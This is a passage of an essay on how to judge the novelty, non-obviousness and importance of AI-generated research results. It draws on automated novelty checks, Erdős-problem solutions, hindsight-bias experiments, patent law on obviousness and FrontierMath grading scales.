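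For the new ideas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3,000 proposals based on papers from late 2025. Another LLM compared these with the literature from before and after March 2026. The researchers kept 400 proposals that had at least one contribution the LLM found in the later papers and none it found in the earlier ones. They call these "later-realized" ideas, because human researchers later published part of what the model had proposed. The table shows how many proposals of each kind the checks rejected. A perfect check would score 100, 0 and 0.

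| Check | Disguised papers | Same proposals, original removed | Later-realised ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 100.0% | 23.9% | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100.0% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 96.8% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 96.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |

The first column is misleading on its own. Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy, but only because it rejects nearly everything. AutoResearchClaw kept every good idea, but it also let through copies at every level of disguise except the mildest. Neither is useful as evidence of novelty, because their decisions hardly depend on whether anyone has done the work before.

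### Judging claims instead of proposals

ClaimNov differs from most of the other checks in that it first divides a proposal into its claims, usually two or three. Each claim concerns a problem, a method, a result or a resource such as a dataset. For each claim the program retrieves similar claims from earlier papers, at least ten where there are enough, and an LLM rates from 1 to 5 how fully each of them covers it. The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and sorts them so that *e*₁ is the highest. With *k* earlier claims, the coverage of the new claim is

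*a* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), with *k* terms in each sum,

and its novelty is 1 − *a*. A stronger LLM then reads the claims, their closest matches and the scores, and decides whether any single paper already does substantially what the whole proposal describes.

The final step is necessary because the formula is a poor test of prior art. A claim is old if even one earlier paper contains it. But suppose one of ten earlier claims covers the new claim completely and the other nine are unrelated. Then *e*₁ = 1 and the rest are 0, so *a* is about 1/2 and the formula still counts the claim as half new.

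The argument for judging claims separately is that nearly all good research combines something new with something old. A check that can only accept or reject a whole proposal must either ignore the old part or reject the new part along with it. To test this, Liu and colleagues inserted one contribution from an earlier paper into each of 100 ideas that were later realised. ClaimNov kept 91 of them, CoI-Agent 76 and AI Scientist 18. When the researchers removed the list of claims and gave the final LLM the most similar abstracts instead, it kept 68.

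ClaimNov was worse at identifying which part was old. It identified the source of the inserted contribution in only 25 of the 100 cases. The researchers also tested it on 160 proposals they had made from real conference submissions. For each submission, a reviewer had said that some contribution already existed in a particular paper. ClaimNov picked out the paper the reviewer had named 21 per cent of the time. Simply choosing the paper whose text was most similar to the whole proposal succeeded 37 per cent of the time.

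A small human audit raises a more serious doubt about whether the later-realised ideas were new. Annotators compared each of 45 ideas with the 20 most similar earlier papers and found that only 28 were new. The sample deliberately included some doubtful cases, but after correcting for this, the researchers still estimate that only 60 per cent of all 400 ideas were new. The table therefore counts some correct rejections as errors. ClaimNov rejected 2 of the 28 new ideas and none of the 17 old ones, while AI Scientist rejected 11 of each. In another group of generated ideas, the annotators judged that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of the nine, and the simpler judge that read abstracts rejected seven.

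The numbers are small and each idea had only one annotator, but the results suggest that ClaimNov detects a disguised published paper much more reliably than a model's idea that someone had already published. The second case matters more for claims about AI insight, because few people try to pass off a paraphrased conference paper as a discovery. The checks also had an easier task than they would in practice. In the test with disguised papers, the original was one of at most 20 on the list, whereas a real search has to find it among millions.

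### Problems listed as open

In mathematics, people often rely on lists of open problems instead of searching the literature themselves. These lists are only as reliable as their maintainers' own searches. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, changed the wording when he passed on the news, writing that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and that all of them had been open for decades.

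Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about. Bloom explained that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

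Sellke's wording was accurate because it referred to Bloom's list, whereas Weil's referred to everything mathematicians had ever done, which nobody had checked. The model had still been useful, because it found papers that a specialist had looked for and missed. Bubeck and colleagues, including Sellke and Weil, published their account a month later. They put these finds in a chapter on literature search and GPT-5's own work on Erdős problems in a chapter on new results.

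Google DeepMind was more careful when it tried the same list a few months later. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia, an agent built on the company's Gemini model, 700 problems marked open. Aletheia proposed solutions and filtered them, and human experts checked those that remained for correctness and searched for earlier solutions. According to the abstract of the February 2026 version, they found apparently new solutions to five of the 13 problems they addressed, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

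By November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) put the number of open problems that Aletheia had solved on its own at four. The count had been higher, but the researchers had just reclassified problem 935 after concluding that Aletheia had rediscovered a known result. Corrections of this kind can only lower the count, so any count of new solutions is an upper limit.

Aletheia may have worked out the rediscovered proof independently, or it may have reproduced it from its training data without any sign of doing so. Feng and colleagues call the latter "subconscious plagiarism", and an example of such uncredited reuse occurred in First Proof, a test made up of research problems. The finished proof may look the same in both cases, so finding the earlier paper rules out H-creativity but doesn't settle whether the proof was P-creative.

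*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, warns against dividing 13 by 700 and calling the result a success rate. The 13 include problems for which the system only found an existing paper, and nobody had established that all 700 were open. The survey also counts entries in a public register of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It reports 57 problems for which nobody had found comparable earlier work, and another 24 for which somebody found such work only after the AI had produced its answer. So for about 30 per cent of these 81 problems, a solution that at first looked new turned out to have a precedent.

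Earlier solutions can also turn up where researchers wouldn't think to look. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that Erdős problem 397 had appeared in the 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a newer collection of open research problems, had to drop one in group theory because its answer had already been published. Its compilers plan to keep updating the status of the others.

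Even when an answer is new, the question may not be the one that mathematicians had in mind. Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Problem 654 asks whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, with half the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical line, in mirror-image pairs on either side of the crossing. Each point on the vertical line is equally far from both members of a horizontal pair, so the *n*/2 horizontal points give only *n*/4 distances. The other points on the vertical line add fewer than *n*/2, so the total is less than 3*n*/4. Aletheia chose powers of 2 for the positions on one line and powers of 3 on the other, which ensures that no circle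 passes through four points.

The proof is correct and answers the question on Bloom's website. But in two other publications Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules this arrangement out. Aletheia tried that version too and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count the problem as only partly solved, though they could have reported a complete solution if they had used the website's wording. Anyone who sets a criterion in advance has to specify the statement of the problem as well as the literature to search.

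Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An idea can be new because nobody had looked for it, and even with a complete reference set, a judge cannot tell whether nobody had tried the problem or everyone who tried had failed.

### Results that nobody has published

The last reference set includes what people know but have not published. For example, Google's AI co-scientist produced a hypothesis that matched a team's unpublished finding about superbugs, bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. Since the answer was not in print, the system could not have copied it from the literature. But the hypothesis was not H-creative, because the team had thought of it first.

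The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 led to a dispute with researchers in Copenhagen over unpublished work. An automated novelty check would have missed that work. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the co-scientist first discards hypotheses that it recognises as old, then compares the rest with web search results or papers that the scientists supply. Neither source contains findings that a laboratory has not yet shared.

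A participant in Demski's discussion found that the team in the superbug case had given the system an earlier, related result. The participant suspected that other teams with amazing results had also supplied many clues, and had chosen problems they already knew had a satisfying answer.

Supplying earlier work is fair. Human scientists also start from what their colleagues have published, and the team could hardly have asked a sensible question without some background. But the system then gets credit only for the step from the earlier finding to the new one. If the earlier paper nearly stated the hypothesis, that step was small. Nobody in the discussion established how large it was. The team could estimate it by running the co-scientist many times with the paper and many times without it, and comparing how often the right hypothesis appeared.

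## Can non-obviousness be judged without hindsight?

How much credit Google's co-scientist deserves for the superbug hypothesis depends on how easily an informed person could have reached it from the team's earlier paper. This is a question about non-obviousness, the degree to which informed people could not have foreseen an idea, or its success, from what they knew. Non-obviousness is the least stable of the three parts of a novel insight because surprise depends on the observer and the moment. It fades once the observer understands the result, so nobody can repeat the measurement on the same person. By contrast, the literature from before a given date stays the same, and anyone can time an algorithm again later.

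Gowers described this happening in August, when experts were amazed by OpenAI's solutions but then came to think that a small hint would have been enough to find them. They may have been right, because studying a proof shows which known ideas it uses. They may also have been influenced by hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was more foreseeable than it was. Experts can't tell by introspection whether their revised view is accurate or biased.

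### How strong is hindsight bias?

*Hindsight ≠ foresight (Fischhoff, 2003)*, a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes three experiments with Israeli students. In the main one, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, followed by four possible outcomes. One group read only this. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of the outcomes as true, so three of these groups received false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. The table shows the average estimates for one version of the Gurkha story, with 20 students in each group.

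| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four different events. In every one, the students who thought an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability, and the mean difference was 10.8 percentage points. If we used the probabilities for a British victory as Simonton's *v*, surprise would fall from 0.66 to 0.43. Students' odds for a reported outcome rose by a larger factor when the outcome had seemed less likely, so hindsight may most distort judgments of the most surprising results.

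The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they considered important. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Mathematicians may do something similar when they finish a proof and notice all the earlier lemmas that pointed towards it.

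Fischhoff acknowledged that an outcome can be real evidence, since somebody who hears that the British won may reasonably conclude that caution matters in mountain warfare. But this doesn't justify the results of the other two experiments. When 80 students had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still rated its likelihood 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who had not heard the outcome, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. A referee faces the same task when judging whether a proof would have been obvious to a colleague last year.

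People also misremember their own predictions once they believe they know the outcome. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. So an expert's memory of having expected a result can't replace a forecast written down beforehand.

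The evidence from replications is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The database records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures because they found smaller effects or none. So it would be unwise to correct an expert's judgement by a fixed 10 points. Fischhoff's students also chose from a list of four outcomes, whereas nobody can list a new idea beforehand. His figures concern whether people expected something to succeed, not how far a reader overestimates the chance that somebody would have thought of it.

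### What patent law does about it

Patent examiners and courts read a full description of an invention before deciding whether it was obvious. In 1851 the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because the change took no more skill than an ordinary mechanic had. Judges then disagreed for a century about what counted as "invention". The Patent Act of 1952 replaced that word with a test of whether the invention as a whole would have been obvious, when it was made, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Congress has since changed the test to judge obviousness as of the date the application was filed.

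In *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the US Supreme Court set out how to judge whether an invention is obvious. A court first establishes what the prior art contains, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill is ordinary in the field. It may also consider outside evidence, including commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and failed attempts by others. Unmet needs and failed attempts are especially useful because they date from before anyone knew the answer.

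William Graham patented a clamp that let the shank of a plough give way when it hit a rock. His earlier clamp had held the shank above a hinge plate, and the new one held it below, where it could flex along its whole length. The Court assumed that no earlier device had this arrangement but still found the patent invalid, because a skilled person who wanted the shank to flex freely would have seen that it shouldn't be boxed in by the hinge. Graham relied heavily on the advantage of free flexing in court but had not mentioned it to the Patent Office, which shows that inventors can also improve their account of an invention afterwards.

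The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, later tried to keep hindsight out with a stricter rule, under which a combination of known parts was obvious only if something had taught, suggested or motivated people to combine them. This made decisions more predictable, but it risked protecting trivial combinations that nobody had bothered to write about. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc* (2007), a case about an adjustable vehicle pedal, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Federal Circuit's decision. In the main passage, reproduced in KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton*, the Court reasoned that if a problem needs solving and people already know of a few options with foreseeable results, a skilled person has good reason to try them. If one works as expected, the success probably took only ordinary skill. The Court still told judges to beware of hindsight,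 but thought the Federal Circuit had drawn the wrong conclusion from the danger.

Much of this applies to AI. An evaluator can name the observer, set the date, list the prior art and state the difference before asking whether the step was obvious. Under the 1952 act, the way somebody made an invention also doesn't count against it, and according to the official note, long experimentation and a flash of genius are equally acceptable. By this standard, trying many things until one worked doesn't count against an AI system, but it does count against the system if experts had already identified the few things worth trying and expected one of them to work.

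The level of skill doesn't carry over so easily from patent law. Modest improvements can be patented, but nobody would be impressed to learn that an AI system had surprised an average engineer. The person of ordinary skill is also a legal fiction, who knows all the relevant prior art but has only ordinary creativity. No human specialist has read that much. An older LLM might come closer, and evaluators can test it on the same problem. Courts see an invention before anyone has asked what experts expected, but for a known open problem, evaluators of an AI system can ask beforehand.

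### Measuring surprise before the answer

A model trained to predict people's choices can estimate how likely a choice was without being affected by anyone's knowledge of the result. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, contained such a model, called a policy network. Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains that this network predicted the next move so that the program could concentrate on promising ones. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that the program's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. By the same measure, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win it, was equally unlikely.

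With 36 stones played, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing at random would have been about thirty times as likely to play move 37 as the reported odds imply. But a Go board has many unlikely moves. If 300 of those points each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, an expert would still play one of them 3 per cent of the time. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and good. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that AlphaGo must have valued the move very highly to choose it despite such a low probability. The odds therefore measure Simonton's *p*, the chance of having the idea. They don't measure *v*, the prior knowledge that the idea would work, and AlphaGo's own estimates gave it good reason to expect that the move would.

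*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) suggests measuring surprise in mathematics as in Go, by the probability an AI model assigns to a new statement. This is harder in mathematics because the possible statements are not as easy to list as the possible moves in Go. Even a dull page of mathematics is extremely improbable word for word, so someone has to decide which wordings express the same idea and add up their probabilities.

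Experts can supply probabilities too. When Google Research announced AlphaGo in early 2016, it noted that experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol within months. A dated forecast like this makes it hard to claim later that everyone expected the victory, but it only concerns whether a problem will be solved, not how.

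To learn about the method, an evaluator could ask specialists who haven't seen the solution to list the approaches they would try and estimate each one's probability of success. If none of them lists the solution's main idea, *p* is low. If several list it but give it little chance of success, *v* is low. The evaluator can do this even after the AI system has finished, as long as the specialists know nothing about the answer. The evaluator could also test Gowers's remark about a small hint by giving the hint to such specialists and counting how many find the proof.

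The failure of earlier models is the nearest equivalent to the "failure of others" in patent law, and it is much easier to document. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3 per cent. First Proof's organisers tried the test's research problems on existing models beforehand.

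However, earlier models may have failed at a problem only because it is laborious. Scientific American reports that in one First Proof problem the AI used a strategy that the problem's authors had identified but found too tedious to pursue. Even if an earlier model had failed at this problem a hundred times, the strategy would still have been obvious. Evaluators should therefore check whether the earlier models produced the main idea but couldn't carry it out, or never produced it.

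### Can proof complexity replace surprise?

Barkeshli and colleagues also define newness without referring to anyone's expectations. One of their ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics by itself is that it can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning not easy to prove from what the machine already knows.

Let *Cₜ* be the corpus, the collection of definitions and results known at time *t*, and let *l*(*s*) be the length of a statement *s*. The complexity of a proof *p* is the total length of its statements, *c*(*p*) = Σ *l*(*s*). The complexity of a theorem *P* is that of its simplest proof:

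*m*(*P*) = min *c*(*p*), taken over all proofs *p* of *P*.

A theorem is new if *m*(*P*) is large relative to *Cₜ*. Suppose a theorem is 20 symbols long and its simplest proof from the corpus needs three intermediate statements, of 30, 40 and 50 symbols. If statements quoted from the corpus aren't counted, *m* is 140. Later somebody publishes a lemma that makes one 30-symbol statement enough, and *m* falls to 50. With a threshold of 100, the theorem was new before the lemma appeared but would not be new afterwards. The two verdicts don't conflict, because each is relative to the corpus at a particular date. An evaluator can also recover the old verdict by deleting the lemma from the corpus, but can't make an expert forget having read it.

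No program can compute *m* for every statement. A program could list all possible proofs in order of complexity and stop at the first one that proves *P*, but if *P* has no proof, it will never stop. Barkeshli and colleagues note that *m* is still computable over any finite part of mathematics. When an AI system has already proved the theorem, the program will eventually stop, because only finitely many proofs are simpler than the known one. But the search may be too long to run, since with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 symbols to check.

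In practice, an evaluator knows only that *m* is no greater than the complexity of the simplest proof anyone has found. A simpler proof or an overlooked paper can later show that the theorem was less new than it seemed.

If a known proving program fails to find a proof within a known computing budget, the proof's complexity, *m*, is probably above some rough limit. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that the time to find a proof grows as *T* ≈ *b*^(*αm*), where *b* is the effective number of options at each step and *α* is a constant of about 1. If *b* is 1.1 and *α* is 1, a program that can take 10¹² steps will find proofs up to a complexity of about 290, and a thousand times as many steps raises this only to about 362. The limit is therefore not very sensitive to the budget, but it is much more sensitive to the definitions available. The longest proof in Mathlib, the main library for Lean,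 has about 600 lines, but written out as a tree in Lean's most basic terms it would have about 10¹⁰⁴.

The more serious difficulty is that complexity doesn't measure non-obviousness. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a long chain of statements, but a schoolchild can follow the procedure. The cap-set proof that Gowers admires is a few pages long, yet experts had missed it for years. A better measure would count choices instead of symbols, by adding up −log₂ *qᵢ* over all the steps of a proof, where *qᵢ* is the probability a dated model gives to the *i*-th step. A thousand forced steps would then add nothing, while two steps as unlikely as move 37 would add about 27. This combines proof complexity with the probability measure, and it has the same weakness, since somebody must choose the model and decide what counts as a step.

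Barkeshli and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro to rate five existing systems on their criteria. On whether AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can recognise a new theorem, Claude answered yes, Gemini answered no, and ChatGPT answered partly. The models split the same way over Graffiti, a program that makes conjectures about networks. Even with a precise formula, people or models can disagree if they don't calculate it.

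### When the tools improve

All these measures need an observer, and informed observers increasingly have AI systems available to them. Whether standard AI tools can produce an idea is still an unstable test of obviousness, because the tools keep improving.

*Novel ideas and LLMs*, an undated blog post, takes it as an axiom that LLMs cannot provide novel ideas, so any idea ChatGPT can produce isn't novel. The author had once posted ten reasons why opinion polls differ from election results. ChatGPT gave a similar list, so the author concluded that the original post had not been novel. This is a sensible quick check on a person's blog post, but it is circular as a test of AI, because any idea the AI produces is counted as not novel. It also fails for human ideas that models have since learned, such as special relativity, which was novel in 1905 even though ChatGPT can now explain it.

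*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) makes a more careful proposal for judging papers as human contributions. An evaluator should subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive reformulation or a new concept. Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, doesn't think anyone can reliably detect hidden AI use from prose style, so the evaluator should assume the same tools for every paper.

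This test is fair both to authors who admit to using AI and to those who don't. Guo uses it to ask what the human added, and it isn't circular for that purpose, because a contribution that any colleague could get from a standard tool is a weak reason to promote someone. It would be circular as a definition of insight, since nothing that a standard AI tool produced could ever qualify. The result also depends heavily on when someone applies the test. Guo counts finding relevant ideas in distant fields among the strengths of current tools. By that standard, Don Swanson might get little credit for connecting fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome in 1986, when no such tools existed.

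Others redefine mathematics itself. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that theorems, proofs and refutations were always the "residue" of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. Many mathematicians would have agreed before LLMs existed, and since Collas says "always", the same standard applies to human proofs. But if only human understanding counts, whether an AI system has had an insight is decided before anyone examines its work.

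A dated baseline avoids the circularity. The evaluator picks a date and lists the people and AI systems that represent what was possible then, the material they may read, and how many attempts they get. The list must exclude the system being tested. An idea is non-obvious as of that date if those on the list never or only rarely produce it. Suppose the baseline for 1 October 2026 consists of three public models with 100 attempts each and five specialists with a week each. If none of them finds the main idea of a proof that a new model produces in November, the idea was non-obvious as of 1 October. That judgment stands even if models running on any phone can produce the idea in 2028. The same baseline would apply to a proof that a person produced in November.

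The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Graham*. It said that its standard had not changed, but that technology had advanced, so inventors now had to do more to earn a patent. Mathematicians in 2028 will also have to do more for a result to count as non-obvious, because their baseline will include the tools of 2028. A verdict of non-obviousness from that year will mean something different from one given in 2026, so nobody can count a field's insights simply by adding the two together.

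Keeping a baseline is also hard. Companies retire old models, so evaluators have to run the attempts before that happens or use models whose weights they can store. Human specialists can't serve as a baseline for long, because they will soon hear about the result. The number of attempts also matters, because even a model that rarely produces the idea will almost certainly produce it given enough attempts.

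Barkeshli and colleagues mention the idea of training an LLM only on the mathematics known up to a certain time and comparing its discoveries with those that humans went on to make. This experiment could reconstruct a baseline after the event, and an evaluator could apply the same procedure to famous human results and recent AI ones. But a model trained on the literature of 1900 would have far less training data than a current LLM, so its failure to find an idea would be weak evidence that mathematicians of the time couldn't have found it. The experimenters would also have to exclude later textbooks and histories that describe old mathematics in modern terms.

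The choice of comparison date alone can determine whether a result is judged non-obvious. If developers release a slightly better model every month and evaluators always compare it with last month's, each new result may look like a small, predictable step, while the same results may look astonishing compared with models from two years earlier. Evaluators therefore need a rule for choosing the date, such as one year before the system's training cutoff, and need to adopt it before they know which date would favour the result.

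## How can the importance of a result be fixed in advance?

A dated baseline can help show that an idea was not obvious, but not that it was valuable. A novel insight must also have value, and a correct theorem may have very little. A theorem's value often depends on what other people later do with it. Thomas Bloom, who helped edit the collection of open problems described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, warns there that the true importance of a solution may take years or decades to appear. According to *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, Erdős compared some problems to marshmallows, which give a moment's pleasure, and others to acorns, which can grow into oaks. He admitted that he couldn't guarantee which was which.

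Importance can also shrink quickly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and nobody had previously excluded them from a strip of fixed width. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) called the significance of the result unprecedented, if true. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis 45 days later. It puts the real part of all the zeros in question at exactly 1/2, so the October theorem now follows from a stronger one. The method behind the October theorem may still be useful, but someone who graded the theorem's importance when it was released would probably grade it lower today.

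An evaluator can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking how much people want the answer to a question before anyone has answered it. But this measures the value of the answer, not of the ideas that lead to it. A sixteenth-century list of open problems might have included finding a formula for cubic equations. Few people use that formula now, but scientists and engineers routinely use the complex numbers that mathematicians needed to make sense of it. Complex numbers could not have been on the list, because nobody can list a concept before thinking of it. New questions are missing from such lists for the same reason. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt's remark that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

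### Lists of open problems

The usual way to fix a result's importance is to use a list of open problems that somebody compiled before the AI system tried them. If experts had just called a problem important, it is hard to call it trivial after the system solves it. The lists differ in who chose the problems and what the choice favours.

| List | Who chose the problems | What the choice favours |
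|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | Erdős posed or popularised them, and Bloom has collected them since 2023 | Number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, at every level of importance |
| Top ten Erdős problems (April 2026) | Bloom | Problems that have led to decades of deep work |
| Smale's problems (1998) | Stephen Smale | 18 major problems for the next century |
| 100 open problems (since 2018) | Ben Green | Green's own interests, such as additive combinatorics |
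| FrontierMath: Open Problems (50 problems) | Mathematicians proposed them, and Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik reviewed them | Problems whose answers a program can check |
| FrontierMath Erdős (68 problems, August 2026) | Bloom | Difficult and interesting Erdős problems that someone can state in Lean |

Bloom helped to choose four of the six, so these lists are not independent opinions about what matters.

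Erdős ranked some of his problems by offering prizes, which Quanta Magazine reports ranged from $10 or $25 into the thousands. The amounts reflected how important he thought a problem was, how difficult, or both, so they don't measure importance alone. Bloom's website, which recorded 565 problems as solved and 652 as open in August 2026, doesn't rank them. A system that solves one may have answered a question that interested only Erdős. Bloom has criticised people for using the site as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and how much people had already worked on them.

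Bloom published the top ten because some observers had seen AI solve easy Erdős problems and concluded that all of them were trivial. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the list included the unit distance conjecture a month before OpenAI's model refuted it. This is unusually good evidence that the result matters, since a specialist had called the problem important without knowing that it was about to be resolved. The list is less useful for measuring progress. METR points out that Bloom combined some problems and included others because they lead to interesting areas, even though they were technically already solved.

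FrontierMath: Open Problems comes closer to what a criterion needs, because every problem gets a grade in advance. Epoch AI uses four grades:

- **Moderately interesting:** someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has connections to broader questions.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their median work addressed problems like this, though few people outside the subfield would take an interest.
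- **Major advance:** the median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would notice the solution and probably find time to learn roughly how it works.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any field would be interested in the result, which might be among the best of the year.

The lowest grade depends partly on facts that anyone can look up. The others are predictions about how mathematicians will react. Someone could test these predictions with a survey after a problem is solved, but the answers would be hard to interpret, because people may take more notice of a proof if an AI system produced it.

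The need for checkable answers also excludes most of mathematics. A program can check a particular number or graph, but it cannot check that no object of a given kind exists. Romik notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have fitted the format but a proof would not, so the list could not include the most celebrated theorem of 2026. Epoch AI also guesses that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required form, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

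When Epoch AI was unsure about a grade, it chose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after somebody had solved it, but it later had to do so anyway. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved a "moderately interesting" problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the organisation removed this problem in July because, in hindsight, it had not met the minimum standard. It had removed another problem in March after deciding that no solution would be publishable. Epoch AI may have been right both times, and it recorded the changes openly, but the hypergraph problem's original grade failed the test of constancy over time within months. An evaluator should keep the grade that a problem had on the day of the attempt and report any later correction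 beside it.

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 of the 652 open problems. A solution to each had to be interesting to many people in the field and worthy of a high-level journal "if produced by a human", so AI and people are held to the same standard. Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "very personal and subjective". Bloom admits to favouring his own subjects, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum).

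Because the list is fixed, it also shows how often AI systems fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each got one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 as solved by anyone, many of them in OpenAI's release that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. These solutions are strong evidence that AI systems now answer questions that at least one leading specialist had already called important.

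Solving a famous problem is weaker evidence that an AI system has important ideas than that it can produce important results. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. In July, Epoch AI thought that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that nobody could tell in advance which problems would need new theory. Leech and colleagues therefore score significance and originality separately. They called the significance of the October theorem about the zeta function unprecedented, but quoted one commentator who described its originality as "nothing much".

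Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI's release covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had produced that ranking. LLM judges often disagree with experts about research questions, so researchers should compare the ranking with mathematicians' opinions before treating it as a measure of value.

### DeepMind's scale for finished results

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for grading results once they exist, and tries it on results from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. The scale rates autonomy and significance separately, which King also recommends for science in general.

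Autonomy has three levels. At level H, the work is primarily human, and the AI contributes at most minor help, such as literature searches or routine proofs that the author could have supplied. At level C, people and AI both contribute something essential. At level A, the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention. Significance has five levels:

| Level | Significance | Criterion |
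|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad contest or an exercise for doctoral students |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but too slight for a professional paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | Good enough for a reputable peer-reviewed journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Important and influential for a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

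Two readers would probably agree that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs at level 4. Level 3 has an outside test, which is acceptance by one of five journals that Feng and colleagues name, but peer review typically takes more than a year, and any grade given before then is a forecast. For example, Gowers said that if a person had submitted the unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the five, it would have deserved acceptance "without any hesitation".

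Level 2 covers nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones. Feng and colleagues made it this wide to avoid disputes about human research. The width will make readers agree more often, which makes their agreement less informative. Suppose two panels each put 80 per cent of results at level 2 and the rest at level 1. They would agree on 68 per cent of results even if they graded at random (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so anyone testing the scale would have to correct for chance agreement.

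Some of the researchers' placements are debatable. They put Aletheia's solution of Erdős problem 1051 at A1 and three other solutions at A0. In the text they also put problem 935 at A0, even though an earlier solution had turned up, but they leave it out of their summary table. They exclude problem 397 because its solution was already in the literature. It is therefore unclear whether a rediscovery belongs at level 0 or nowhere on the scale.

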